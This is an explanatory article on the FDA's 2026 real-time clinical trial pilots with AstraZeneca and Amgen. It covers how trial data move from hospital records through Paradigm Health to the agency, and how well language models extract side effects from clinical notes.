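# The FDA's real-time clinical trials with AstraZeneca and Amgen, and its staff AI tool Elsa

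## How trial results normally reach the FDA, and what changed in April 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine can be sold in the United States. It relies mainly on clinical trials, which study treatments in people, and it normally receives most of a trial's results after the trial has ended. On 28 April 2026, the FDA announced two cancer trials, one run by AstraZeneca and the other by Amgen. Each company is to send the agency selected results while patients are still taking part. The FDA calls such a study a real-time clinical trial (RTCT).

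The FDA also has an AI tool for its employees, Elsa, which it launched in June 2025. PharmaVoice describes it as a large language model for support tasks such as writing and summarising reports. A large language model is an AI system trained on text that writes by predicting what comes next. Some employees have said that Elsa makes up studies. Elsa is separate from the trial feed, and there is no public evidence that it processes results from the two trials.

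### What the FDA decides during drug development

Before anyone takes an experimental drug in a trial, the trial's sponsor, the company or institution legally responsible for it, must send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application (IND). According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for patients, the application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, any earlier results in humans, information about the investigators running the trial, and the study plan, or protocol. The agency has 30 days to review it. It can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, for instance because participants would face an unreasonable risk. Holds are rare. More often the FDA sends comments on the design, which sponsors don't have to follow.

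Testing in people then usually runs through three phases. The figures below are the FDA's own.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred people with the disease | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and prepare Phase 3 | About 33% |
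| 3 | 300 to 3,000 people with the disease | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and find rarer side effects | 25 to 30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering Phase 1 get through all three phases. Phase 1 often uses healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs are tested in patients with the relevant cancer from the start. The two trials of April 2026 are early studies, one Phase 1b and one Phase 2, which limits how much their results can prove. According to the FDA, Phase 2 studies are too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial.

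After the trials, the sponsor files a marketing application, which asks for permission to sell the drug. The FDA's guide still describes an application with data from two large, controlled trials, but in February 2026 Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, another senior official, announced that the agency would by default require only one (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Former FDA officials objected to how the two had developed and announced the policy. The change may be smaller in practice than it sounds. BioPharma Dive pointed out that more than half of the 49 new medicines that came to market in 2020 did so on a single pivotal trial, and the agency may still ask for two in some cases. In June, the FDA issued a draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026),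 on how one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence can meet the legal standard.

In September 2026 the FDA also opened a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The pilot covers the step before Phase 1 and is separate from the real-time trials. By October the health department, the FDA's parent, was considering ending the phased system altogether, according to Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*.

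### The route of one result

When a patient's tumour shrinks during a lymphoma trial, a radiologist reads the scan and writes a report, which goes into the patient's electronic health record (EHR) at the hospital. The shrinkage may count towards one of the trial's endpoints, which are the outcomes it measures, such as tumour response or survival.

In most trials, a research coordinator reads the hospital record and types the relevant values into the electronic data capture (EDC) system, a separate database that holds what the protocol requires. *Data Flow Construction and Quality Evaluation of Electronic Source Data*, a pilot study in China, describes this as the traditional process. Someone then visits the hospital to compare the typed values with the originals. This person often works for a contract research organisation, a company the sponsor hires to carry out parts of the trial.

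*A randomized, double‐blind, placebo‐controlled, dose‐escalating phase IIa trial*, a paper on a drug called Pynegabine, describes the later steps in order. Software checks the entries for logical errors. Monitors and data managers send queries about anything doubtful, and site staff answer them, sometimes over several rounds, until the data are clean. The investigator signs the record electronically and must sign again if anyone revises it. Once the lead researcher, sponsor, statistician and data manager have signed off, an administrator locks the database so that the analysis can start from a fixed set of data. The statistician receives the data only after the lock. The sponsor then analyses the results, writes a study report and submits it to the FDA.

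Many trials also hold results back because they are blinded, meaning that patients, doctors or the sponsor's staff do not know who is getting which treatment. This prevents their expectations from influencing the results. The people running a blinded trial may not know whether the drug is working, even if every value is already in the database. Some trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, an independent group that sees the accumulating results and can advise the sponsor to stop or change the trial.

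This copying and checking takes a lot of labour. Maes, Kalra and colleagues (2025) write in *Accelerating eSource scale-up in oncology clinical trials* that staff duplicate more than half of all trial data this way. They cite an average of five minutes to enter and verify one data point in a cancer trial, and more than 27,000 data points per patient in Phase 1 cancer studies. At five minutes each, 27,000 data points would take about 2,250 hours per patient, more than a year of full-time work, so the average can hardly apply to every item. Still, the complaint is common among people who run trials. Jennifer Litton, who heads clinical research at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, described staff entering data by hand into systems "never made to talk to each" other, in remarks that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reprinted.

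*Feasibility assessment of an EHR-integrated research platform for prospective data collection* (Ghanim, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) measured how long data took to reach the trial database for 82 patients with multiple myeloma at four US cancer practices. The median time from a patient's visit to a database entry was 5.2 days. It was 1.7 days for structured data that software could transfer directly and 9.1 days for data that staff had to extract from free text, the usual format of a radiologist's report. The sponsor also raised 5,617 queries by hand. Half of them took more than about five days to resolve, and roughly one in five took longer than two weeks. The ordinary route is probably slower than these figures suggest, because the study tested a platform built to speed up the transfer and was an observational study of a drug already on the market.

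Sites enter data throughout a trial, typically soon after each visit, but the database lock, full analysis and submission wait until the end. A tumour response in the first month of a two-year study can therefore be in the sponsor's database within weeks and still reach the FDA two years later. *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that Makary, at the April briefing, described sponsors collecting data "after a trial is complete", then entering, analysing and packaging it at the end of each phase. His description combined data collection and entry, which happen during the trial, with the steps that come at the end.

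In *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* (Schell, 2026), Emma Meagher, a senior vice dean at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, described the same chain, in which data move from the source record to the capture system, then to the sponsor, who aggregates the data and sends them to the FDA. In the real-time model, Meagher said, data can go out as soon as someone enters them in the source record.

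Before April 2026, the international guideline on good clinical practice, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes for Europe, already discouraged unnecessary transcription between the source record and the trial database. Under the guideline, trial sites must also report data to the sponsor accurately and on time, and explain any discrepancy with the source. The FDA (2025) issued the same guideline as final guidance in September 2025. Efforts to transfer data directly from hospital records to trial databases therefore predate the real-time trials, and sponsors can pursue them without sending the FDA anything early.

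### What the FDA already receives during a trial

The agency is not in the dark until the study report arrives. Sponsors must tell it quickly about certain dangers, under a rule set out in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule covers a reaction that meets three conditions:

- **Serious:** it causes death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect, or doctors judge it comparably grave.
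- **Unexpected:** the investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug, does not list it, or does not list it in so severe or specific a form.
- **Suspected:** there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it.

The sponsor must report such a reaction within 15 calendar days of determining that the case qualifies. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the limit is 7 days from when the sponsor first receives the information. A single case can be enough to require a report if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as severe liver injury. If the event is common in these patients even without the drug, the sponsor must compare groups and report the event if it occurs more often in those taking the drug. The 15-day limit also applies to worrying findings from other studies or animal tests, and to a clinically important rise in the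 rate of a known serious reaction.

During a trial, the sponsor also sends the FDA less urgent information, such as an annual report on the progress of its studies and notice of new protocols. It can ask for a meeting before filing the IND, after Phase 2 while planning the large trials, and at points in between.

The FDA already received expedited reports of the gravest unexpected events within days, but these reports leave out much that the April trials could add. Sponsors report endpoints as the protocol specifies, ordinarily not through the expedited route. A shrinking tumour is good news and triggers no safety report. An ordinary fever is usually not serious in the legal sense, and it is not unexpected if the brochure already lists it. ABC News' *FDA set to pilot test real-time tracking of clinical trials* (2026) reports that Makary gave reporters two examples of what the FDA would now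 see, a patient's fever and a shrinking tumour.

The rule also allows the FDA to require safety reports in a different format or at a different frequency. A sponsor may propose such a change too, but the head of the responsible review division must agree to it in advance.

### The announcement of 28 April 2026

One of the two steps the FDA announced was the "successful initiation" of two proof-of-concept trials. Both had begun but neither had finished, and the agency reported no results for either drug. AstraZeneca's trial, TRAVERSE, is a Phase 2 study in patients with previously untreated mantle cell lymphoma, and the University of Pennsylvania and MD Anderson are taking part. Amgen's trial, STREAM-SCLC, is a Phase 1b study in limited-stage small cell lung cancer. The final choice of hospitals for Amgen's trial was still under way, so the two trials were at different stages of readiness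 when the FDA announced their initiation.

The FDA had met with each sponsor to settle the criteria for reporting signals, which are safety or efficacy results, defined in advance by the agency and the sponsor, that go to the FDA in place of full patient records. It had received and validated signals for AstraZeneca's trial only. They came through Paradigm Health, whose Study Conduct platform both trials use, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026). The agency concluded that the technical framework was feasible, but did not say how many signals it had received or how it had validated them. By then it had shown that a trial could send signals to the FDA, but not that receiving them helps the agency make faster or better decisions.

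The FDA also requested public comment on a pilot that would be open to more sponsors and would test AI in early-phase trials. It planned to publish selection criteria in July and choose participants in August.

Commissioner Makary said he wanted to speed up the process, because key signals can take years to reach the FDA and the delay slows decisions unnecessarily. The longer-term goal was "real-time, continuous trials across all phases of drug development". At present, a programme generally pauses after one phase while the sponsor and the agency prepare the next. The FDA hopes that reviewers who have followed the results during the trial could shorten or remove that pause. Chief AI Officer Jeremy Walsh spoke of saving "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026).

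Walsh's second aim was to find out whether the FDA could make decisions from less data, using signals alone. Walsh told the briefing that Eglovitch attended that the agency is "overloaded with data". This aim drew less attention than faster delivery but is arguably more radical, because deciding on less evidence might change the standard of proof, while getting the same evidence sooner would not. Walsh did not specify which decisions would qualify, but told ABC News that the agency wanted faster decisions "without compromising any safety".

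Both officials left within weeks. Makary left on 12 May, and Kyle Diamantas, the deputy commissioner for food, became acting commissioner (Axios, *Marty Makary out as FDA chief*, 2026). Walsh left the same week (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026). In early June, Schell wrote that no new champion for the project had emerged.

### Who or what is watching the trials

Makary's examples suggest that FDA officials can watch individual patients during a trial. He told ABC News, for instance, that the agency can see that a patient has a fever "as they have that symptom". Kent Thoelke, Paradigm's chief executive, described narrower access. He told Schell that the FDA is not seeking patient-level data or a raw feed from hospital records, and that it receives only predefined information about the agreed signals. The two accounts are compatible if an event in one patient can trigger a signal while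 the rest of that patient's record stays at the hospital. That reading fits another interview, reprinted by HHS, in which Thoelke said that Paradigm identifies when a signal happens to a patient, then sends it to the sponsor and the agency. "Real time" is also approximate, since Thoelke promised delivery "in days, rather than months" in Paradigm's press release.

Press coverage added AI to the story. Of the 15 headlines HHS collected about the announcement, five mentioned AI. One was Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*, which opened by describing the agency's use of "AI and other data science tools to monitor clinical trials". A reader could easily conclude that an AI system at the FDA monitors the patients in TRAVERSE and warns of problems.

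In its press release, the FDA said that "FDA scientists" view the signals, and it did not announce that AI would do so. The release mentions AI as one of the advances that give sponsors and hospitals the opportunity to run real-time trials, and in Walsh's job title. The confusion is understandable, because the agency published its request for comments on AI in early-phase trials on the same day, and many reports treated the two steps as one. Paradigm does use some AI earlier in the process, where Thoelke credits large language models with helping to process documents.

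## The two cancer trials that send data early

When the FDA made its announcement, Amgen was still choosing hospitals for STREAM-SCLC, but AstraZeneca had finished enrolling patients in TRAVERSE 21 months earlier. The benefit of a live feed depends on how far along a trial is, which harms its drugs cause and how long its endpoints take to measure.

The TRAVERSE details below come from AstraZeneca's registry entry, *A Study of Acalabrutinib Plus Venetoclax and Rituximab* (2023). Newer figures come from PlainTrial's copy of the current record, which has the same title. The FDA gave few such details about STREAM-SCLC, and no public registry entry under that name is easy to find.

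| | TRAVERSE | STREAM-SCLC |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number | NCT05951959 | Not announced |
| Phase | 2 | 1b |
| Drugs | Acalabrutinib, venetoclax and rituximab | Tarlatamab |
| Patients | 108 | Not announced |
| Arms | One for the first year, then two for patients in deep remission | Not announced |
| Randomisation | 1:1, only after the first year | Not announced |
| Blinding | None | Not announced |
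| Primary endpoint | Complete response with no detectable lymphoma in the blood after 13 cycles | Not announced |
| Start | 13 December 2023 | Not announced |
| Expected completion | 7 July 2028 | Not announced |
| Latest known status | Treating and following patients, no longer recruiting | Choosing hospitals (April 2026) |

### TRAVERSE: a year of three drugs, then a test of stopping

Mantle cell lymphoma is a rare cancer of B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. Most patients need treatment as soon as they are diagnosed, usually chemotherapy combined with an antibody. Hawkes, Fletcher and colleagues (2023) write in *Traverse* that chemotherapy can bring long remissions, but it is toxic and almost all patients eventually relapse.

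AstraZeneca's trial, TrAVeRse, is testing a combination of three drugs without chemotherapy. Acalabrutinib, which the company sells as Calquence, blocks BTK, an enzyme B cells use to receive growth signals. Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps cancer cells from dying. Rituximab is an antibody that attaches to CD20, a protein on the surface of B cells, and marks the cells for attack by the immune system. In an earlier Phase 1b study of the same combination, all 21 patients responded, according to OncLive's *Acalabrutinib Plus Venetoclax Rituximab Yields 100 ORR*. With so few patients, the true response rate could have been as low as 84%.

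All patients in TRAVERSE get the same treatment for the first year, which is divided into thirteen 28-day cycles. They take acalabrutinib throughout, start venetoclax in the second cycle, and receive rituximab on the first day of cycles 1 through 12. A central laboratory then tests their blood for minimal residual disease (MRD), meaning traces of lymphoma too small to see on a scan. A patient meets the primary endpoint if scans show a complete response and the blood test finds no lymphoma at a threshold of one cell in 100,000.

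The trial then randomises patients who meet the endpoint either to continue on acalabrutinib or to stop all treatment while doctors watch for a relapse. Those who relapse after stopping can restart the drug. AstraZeneca's *A Multicentre, Phase II, Open-label Study to Evaluate the Efficacy of Acalabrutinib* describes this as a test of whether stopping is feasible. Patients who don't meet the endpoint stay on acalabrutinib for as long as it works and they can tolerate it. The trial has 108 patients in total, so neither randomised group can have more than about 54, which is few for comparing survival.

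TRAVERSE runs at many sites besides MD Anderson and the University of Pennsylvania. Syfrah, a website that tracks registered trials, counted 29 active sites in seven countries. The FDA did not say whether signals come from all of them or how many of the 108 patients the two American centres treat.

### What was left to report by April 2026

The investigators have released interim results with a data cut-off of 31 March 2025, more than a year before the FDA's announcement. By then, 103 of the 108 patients had responded to treatment. The complete response rate was 54% under the Lugano criteria, which the trial uses for its primary endpoint, and 63% as judged by PET-CT scans. Because the rate depends on the criteria, "complete response" needs a precise definition before anyone can send it as a signal.

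Only 12 patients had reached the end-of-treatment assessment, and all 12 met the primary endpoint. In a later count, 73 of the 75 patients who had reached cycle 15 had a complete response on PET-CT and no detectable lymphoma in the blood. These counts leave out patients who dropped out earlier. Eleven had stopped all treatment by March 2025, so the rate among all 108 patients will probably be lower. The investigators planned another update for when all patients should have completed the first year.

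The last patients started treatment in July 2024, so they should have finished all 13 cycles by the end of July 2025 and reached the randomisation point about a month later. By April 2026, the measurements for the primary endpoint were about eight months old. Unless the live feed began well before the FDA announced it, it came too late to speed up the trial's main result.

The early data reporting also started too late to catch tumour lysis syndrome, one of the fastest dangers. Venetoclax can kill so many cancer cells at once that their contents overwhelm the kidneys. To reduce this risk, doctors start at 20 mg a day and raise the dose to 400 mg over five weeks. The last patient should have completed this increase by early October 2024. One patient had a moderate case of the syndrome.

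Other harms were more common and less concentrated in the first weeks. By the March 2025 cut-off, 58% of patients had had at least one severe side effect, most often a shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Eight had severe pneumonia, and three developed atrial fibrillation or flutter, which are abnormal heart rhythms. Patients still taking acalabrutinib can get infections or heart rhythm problems at any time, and a live feed could report these.

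The efficacy data still to come are mostly relapses and deaths. Hawkes and colleagues planned to follow patients for 36 months after the last randomisation, which roughly fits the expected completion date of July 2028. AstraZeneca's registry entry lists yearly comparisons of the two randomised groups over three years. The FDA could learn of each relapse before these comparisons, but it can't tell whether stopping treatment is safe until enough patients have relapsed or gone long enough without relapsing.

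TRAVERSE is therefore a better test of whether the technology works than of whether it speeds up decisions. The FDA has not said whether the signals it validated involved new events or ones already in the trial's database.

### STREAM-SCLC: an approved drug at an earlier stage of disease

Small cell lung cancer is aggressive and hard to treat. HEAL Collaborative's *DeLLphi 306 one pager* (2024) explains to patients that in the limited stage, the cancer is in one lung and possibly the nearby lymph nodes. Once the cancer has spread further, doctors call it extensive-stage.

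Tarlatamab, which Amgen sells as Imdelltra, is an antibody-like protein with two binding ends. One attaches to CD3 on T cells, which are immune cells that can kill other cells, and the other attaches to DLL3 on cancer cells. This brings the T cells close enough to attack. DLL3 is a good target because up to 94% of patients have it on their cancer cells while healthy cells have very little, according to BioSpace's *Amgen’s T-Cell Engager Shows Phase II Promise*.

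The FDA gave tarlatamab accelerated approval in May 2024 and full approval in November 2025, both for extensive-stage disease that had progressed during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The European Commission approved the drug in June 2026, Amgen (2026) announced. Results came out in October from DeLLphi-305, a Phase 3 trial in which patients with extensive-stage disease took tarlatamab with another immunotherapy, durvalumab, as part of their first treatment. Compared with durvalumab alone, the combination cut the risk of death by 58% and extended median survival by more than eight months, according to The Cancer Letter's *Tarlatamab + durvalumab extend median OS for patients with ES-SCLC* (2026).

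None of this proves that the drug helps in the limited stage, where patients have less cancer and doctors often give chemotherapy and radiation together. STREAM-SCLC is an early study in that group. It is separate from DeLLphi-306, Amgen's Phase 3 trial in limited-stage disease, which compares tarlatamab with a placebo and has been running since February 2024.

### Harms that begin within a day

Tarlatamab's best-known danger is cytokine release syndrome. The drug activates T cells, which release cytokines, proteins that stimulate other immune cells. Too many cytokines cause the syndrome. A mild case usually means a fever, but in a severe one, blood pressure and oxygen levels can fall dangerously low.

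OncLive's *FDA Approves Reduced Monitoring Time for First 2 Doses of Tarlatamab* (2026) reports that 57% of 472 patients with extensive-stage disease had cytokine release syndrome, and about 2% had a severe or life-threatening case. The median time to onset was 16 hours, and the range was from the start of the infusion to 15 days. Neurological side effects occurred in 65% of patients, and 7% had severe or worse effects. One in ten patients had symptoms consistent with ICANS, a reaction to immune therapy that can cause confusion, difficulty speaking or seizures. Neurological effects can appear later than the fever of cytokine release syndrome, sometimes weeks into treatment.

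A live feed is more useful for these harms than for anything left to report in TRAVERSE. Because cytokine release syndrome is a known effect of tarlatamab, an ordinary case would not normally trigger an expedited report to the FDA. A feed could show the agency how often the syndrome occurs in limited-stage patients, and how severe it is, while Amgen is still enrolling them. That information could affect the dose or monitoring for later patients.

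Sending data early would do little for the patient who has the reaction, because Paradigm promises delivery in days and half of the cases begin within 16 hours. The hospital's doctors have to recognise and treat the syndrome long before the FDA sees the data.

A symptom can also start well before anyone records it. In September 2026 the FDA cut the recommended monitoring after each of the first two infusions from 22–24 hours to 6–8 hours. Patients should still stay within an hour of suitable medical care for 48 hours, with a caregiver, and have their vital signs checked the next day. But the median onset is 16 hours, so at least half of the cases start after a patient could have left the clinic. If the fever starts at home, the hospital has nothing to send until the patient calls or comes back. STREAM-SCLC may keep its patients under observation for longer, but Makary's claim that the FDA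 can see a fever as it happens is too strong for a drug given with such short monitoring.

### Endpoints that take months or years

Makary's other example was a shrinking tumour, which the FDA would see while the radiologist was reading the scan. In TRAVERSE, doctors assessed patients after cycles 3, 6, 9 and 13, so the first response could not appear until about 12 weeks into treatment. Detecting residual disease took longer. Patients who complete the 13 cycles take acalabrutinib for another 28 days while they wait for the laboratory result and response assessment, and faster data transfer does not speed up either step.

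Researchers use residual disease as an early endpoint because it seems to predict how long a remission will last. OncLive's *MRD Negativity Is Prognostic for Survival* reports on ECHO, a trial of chemotherapy and rituximab with or without acalabrutinib in untreated mantle cell lymphoma. Patients whose blood stayed clear went a median of 70 months without progression or death, against 44 months for those whose traces returned during maintenance treatment. This supports using the test, though the result comes from a different drug combination and does not prove that clearing the blood delays relapse. It also shows how long researchers can wait for later endpoints, since even in the group that did worse, half of the patients went more than three and a half years before their cancer progressed or they died.

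Small cell lung cancer progresses faster, but trials in the limited stage still take years. DeLLphi-306 measures survival and the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Independent reviewers who do not know which treatment a patient received reread the scans, so the endpoint does not depend on the first radiologist's opinion alone. *Study Evaluating Tarlatamab After Chemoradiotherapy in Limited-Stage Small-Cell Lung Cancer (LS-SCLC)*, a listing by the New York cancer centre Montefiore Einstein, puts the trial's primary completion in April 2030, more than six years after it started. Another group plans to start a 430-patient trial of tarlatamab in January 2027, with primary completion estimated for November 2037, according to DataLookout, an online database of trials.

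Early endpoints can also be a poor guide to the eventual benefit. In DeLLphi-304, the Phase 3 trial behind tarlatamab's full approval, tumours shrank in 35% of patients on the drug and 20% on chemotherapy. The median time to progression or death was only one month longer on the drug, at 4.2 months against 3.2. But median survival was 5.3 months longer, at 13.6 months against 8.3, so the scans alone would have understated the drug's benefit.

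### The agreed signals, and why the companies joined

The reporting criteria that the FDA agreed with each sponsor are not public, so it is unclear whether a mild fever after tarlatamab counts as a signal, or which definition of complete response AstraZeneca uses in its feed. In a post that HHS reprinted, Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who chairs the Indian drugmaker Biocon and has no announced role in the project, described the signals as aggregates, such as rates of side effects and percentages of tumours responding. But Paradigm's chief executive has described signals from individual patients. An overall rate would help the FDA compare doses but could hide a single alarming case.

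Both sponsors already knew a good deal about their drugs, which makes it easier to decide in advance what to report. A new drug might cause a harm that nobody thought to include. As a safeguard, the FDA would initially take the routine data as well as the live feed and reassess at the end of the pilot, Makary told the April press conference, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data*. On a separate call with reporters that day, Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's Chief AI Officer, said that signals alone might, for example, support moving a drug from Phase 1 to Phase 2 without a reanalysis of all the data. Of the two trials, only STREAM-SCLC is early enough to test that.

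The two companies gave different reasons for taking part. Amy McKee, a senior vice president for oncology at AstraZeneca, told the press conference that the goal was to move data "as quickly as possible" to bring new therapies to patients sooner.

Amgen's chief medical officer, Paul Burton, put more weight on how the trial itself runs. He told Schell in June that the company's main aim was to learn whether "a more embedded, routine-care-based trial model can work credibly", meaning one in which research takes place as far as possible within patients' ordinary care. Amgen wants to know if this can reduce the burden on patients and hospitals without weakening the science or the ethics, and Burton added that "pragmatic does not mean less rigorous". Amgen could therefore get a useful answer from STREAM-SCLC even if the FDA's decisions get no faster. At the April press conference, Burton had also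 said that the approach was meant to be used alongside traditional and randomised studies.

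## How a result travels from the hospital record to the FDA

AstraZeneca and Amgen both use Paradigm Health for their data feeds. On 30 June, the company called itself the sole technology provider for the FDA's real-time trials (Paradigm Health, 2026). Its Study Conduct platform takes data from hospital records, checks them against the agreed criteria and sends a signal when the data meet them.

The FDA and Paradigm have published this outline but few details. The best evidence on the early steps is the myeloma study by Ghanim and colleagues, which used a connector called Clinical Pipe to move data from hospital records into a trial database. The connector belonged to Flatiron Health, a cancer data company. Paradigm has since bought Flatiron's clinical research unit and built the connector into its own products. But Paradigm developed the FDA feed specifically for this project, so it may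 work differently from Clinical Pipe.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who is responsible | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A symptom, test or scan | An entry in the hospital record | Hospital staff | Which hospitals send signals |
| Extraction | The hospital record | Values in a standard format | Paradigm, probably with hospital staff | Which AI models Paradigm uses here, if any, and their accuracy |
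| Checks | Extracted values | Confirmed or corrected values | In an ordinary trial, the hospital and the sponsor | Whether anyone checks before a signal goes out |
| Comparison | Values and agreed criteria | A signal, or nothing | The FDA and sponsor for the criteria, Paradigm for the software | The criteria |
| Transmission | A signal | The same signal at the sponsor and the FDA | Paradigm | The format, and whether it includes a patient code |
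| Display | A signal | Information for a reviewer | The FDA | Who watches, how often, and how they respond |

### Entry in the hospital record

A nurse types a temperature into a field in the hospital record, the laboratory's computer adds a blood count, and a radiologist dictates a report on a scan. Software can copy the temperature and blood count directly, but not the radiologist's report, which is free text. If hospital staff record something late or incorrectly, the delay or error affects every later step.

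An accurate note can also mislead. *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor may mention a side effect as possible, as unlikely, or as a risk of the treatment. Even if the patient has the problem, the drug may not have caused it.

Ordinary care also leaves out some of what a trial needs, such as a formal severity grade for each side effect. In Ghanim and colleagues' study, hospital staff filled in extra forms inside the health record to supply these grades, along with relevant medical history and other medicines. The researchers assigned 43% of the study's 43,941 data points to these forms. Another 9% had to go straight into the trial database by hand, and 33% were in notes. Only 15%, such as laboratory results and vital signs, were structured data that software could copy. Taking data directly from the health record therefore still involves a lot of typing, since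 someone had to fill in a form for more than half of the study's data points.

### Extraction and structuring

Software copies structured values using FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health records. For free text, Ghanim and colleagues had trained abstractors read the documents in the connector and fill in data forms. Hospital staff then opened the connector, chose what to send and clicked to transfer it, about ten data points at a time. This was much faster than waiting for the end of a trial, but the data did not flow continuously.

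The connector transferred 67% of the data points and staff typed in the rest, although it could in principle have transferred 91%. Some staff were unsure whether to enter data themselves or wait for the abstractors. The connector also couldn't report that a laboratory test had not been done, so someone had to enter that by hand. This could be a serious gap in a safety feed, because a rule that looks for abnormal results produces no signal whether the result was normal or nobody did the test.

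Paradigm Health (2026) described the study more favorably in a press release on 8 April, writing that automated transfer had collected more than 99% of the data elements. In the paper, 99% is the share of 4,568 essential data points that were not missing, regardless of how they were collected.

Paradigm may now use language models for some of the abstractors' work. Its system processes doctors' notes, pathology reports and imaging to find patients who qualify for a trial, according to *Ochsner Health, Paradigm Health Partnership Expands Clinical Trial Access* (Caffrey, 2026). Kent Thoelke, Paradigm's chief executive, has also mentioned language models, but neither statement proves that a language model extracts the facts behind the FDA's signals.

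Such a model could be useful in Amgen's trial. Tarlatamab can cause cytokine release syndrome, as can CAR-T therapy, which treats patients with their own engineered T cells. Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes* that doctors often record the side effects of CAR-T only in notes. They used GPT-4 to search notes from the 30 days after the infusion for each side effect, its date, its grade and its treatment. A useful signal about tarlatamab would probably need to include at least the side effect, its date and its grade.

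### Checks by the hospital and the sponsor

Direct transfer from the health record seems to reduce the need for sponsor queries. Excluding out-of-range test results, the sponsor in Ghanim and colleagues' study queried 5.2% of the values that staff had typed into the database, compared with 2.0% of values from the forms, 1.5% of those from notes and 0.5% of structured data. But these rates don't include plausible mistakes that nobody queried.

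The checks also take time. Of the sponsor's queries, 71% concerned values that were missing at first. Corrections to data from notes were the slowest, and a quarter of those queries took more than five weeks to resolve. A feed meant to deliver data within days would have to send some of it before these checks are finished.

Study Conduct sends signals to the sponsor and the FDA at the same time, according to Clinical Research News. This suggests that the sponsor does not clean the data first. Someone at the hospital may confirm an event before Study Conduct sends the signal, but neither Paradigm nor the FDA has described such a step.

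Schell quoted a LinkedIn comment by Sarah Moeller, a consultant who helps companies prepare for regulatory inspections. Moeller objected that real-time reporting does not ensure that anyone has monitored or queried the data, or that patients gave proper consent. Her objection is a good reason not to treat an early signal as a final result. It is a weaker reason to withhold the signal, because sponsors already have to send the FDA some safety reports within 7 or 15 days, long before they have cleaned the trial's data.

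The FDA is still collecting data from the two trials in the usual way, so it can find out later how often the early signals were wrong. Jennifer Litton of MD Anderson supported this approach in Healio's *Real-time clinical trials may ‘fundamentally transform’ research landscape* (2026) and said that the first version would not be perfect. The most useful results would be the share of signals that the final data contradict and the share of real events that never produced a signal, but the FDA has published neither.

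### From the criteria to the reviewer's screen

Software then compares the data with the agreed criteria. Suppose one criterion is a temperature of at least 38°C within 14 days of a dose. The software needs the temperature, the time of the reading and the time of the dose. If these meet the criterion, it creates a signal. This comparison does not require AI, and the same data always give the same result.

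The rule can still fail if its input is wrong or missing. If someone enters a normal Fahrenheit temperature in a Celsius field, the software raises a false alarm. If a patient reports a fever by phone and the nurse mentions it only in a note, the software sends no signal unless the extraction step picks it up. Efficacy rules are harder to write because they also require choosing a definition of response, as TRAVERSE's two complete response rates show.

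Paradigm then sends the signal to the sponsor and the FDA. The company describes the transfer as traceable and auditable, which should allow an inspector to follow a signal back to the hospital entry it came from. Without a patient code in the signal, the FDA could not tell whether two reported fevers occurred in one patient or two. The system also needs a way to withdraw a signal that turns out to be wrong, but the FDA has not announced one.

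It is unclear when the signals started. Thoelke told Caffrey in August that Paradigm had been running real-time trials with both companies since December, sending "eligibility and safety signals". But TRAVERSE had finished enrolling well before December, and Amgen was still choosing hospitals in April. Thoelke may have been counting the preparatory work, or Paradigm may have tested the system on data that AstraZeneca already had.

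FDA reviewers see the signals through the cloud, but the agency has not explained what they do next. An alarming signal is of little use unless someone is responsible for looking at it and contacting the sponsor.

### Where AI fits in

Paradigm calls its platform "AI-powered", a term that covers several kinds of software. A language model is most useful for extracting facts from free text. A connector can copy a blood count and a simple rule can compare it with a threshold, so neither step needs a language model. The FDA has not announced plans to use Elsa or any other AI to interpret the signals it receives.

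AI could therefore affect what the FDA sees even if the agency runs no AI itself. If a model misses a side effect in a doctor's note, the rule can't flag it and the reviewer gets no signal.

### How well language models find side effects

A model can miss a side effect or report one that did not happen. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

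F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

A perfect score is 1.

Bejan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the records of 442 patients who had taken checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can make the immune system attack healthy organs. The records came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and seven Roche trials. For each document, the researchers gave the model a list of side effects and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the treatment had caused each one. They then combined the answers for each patient and compared them with the side effects that clinical experts had identified.

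The models found most of the side effects but also reported many that the experts had not. Their sensitivity, the share of side effects they found, ranged from 74% to 88%, according to the review *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*. Another review, *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, gives F1 scores of about 0.56 to 0.59 for the two hospitals. Grouping the side effects by organ raised the scores to between 0.61 and 0.66.

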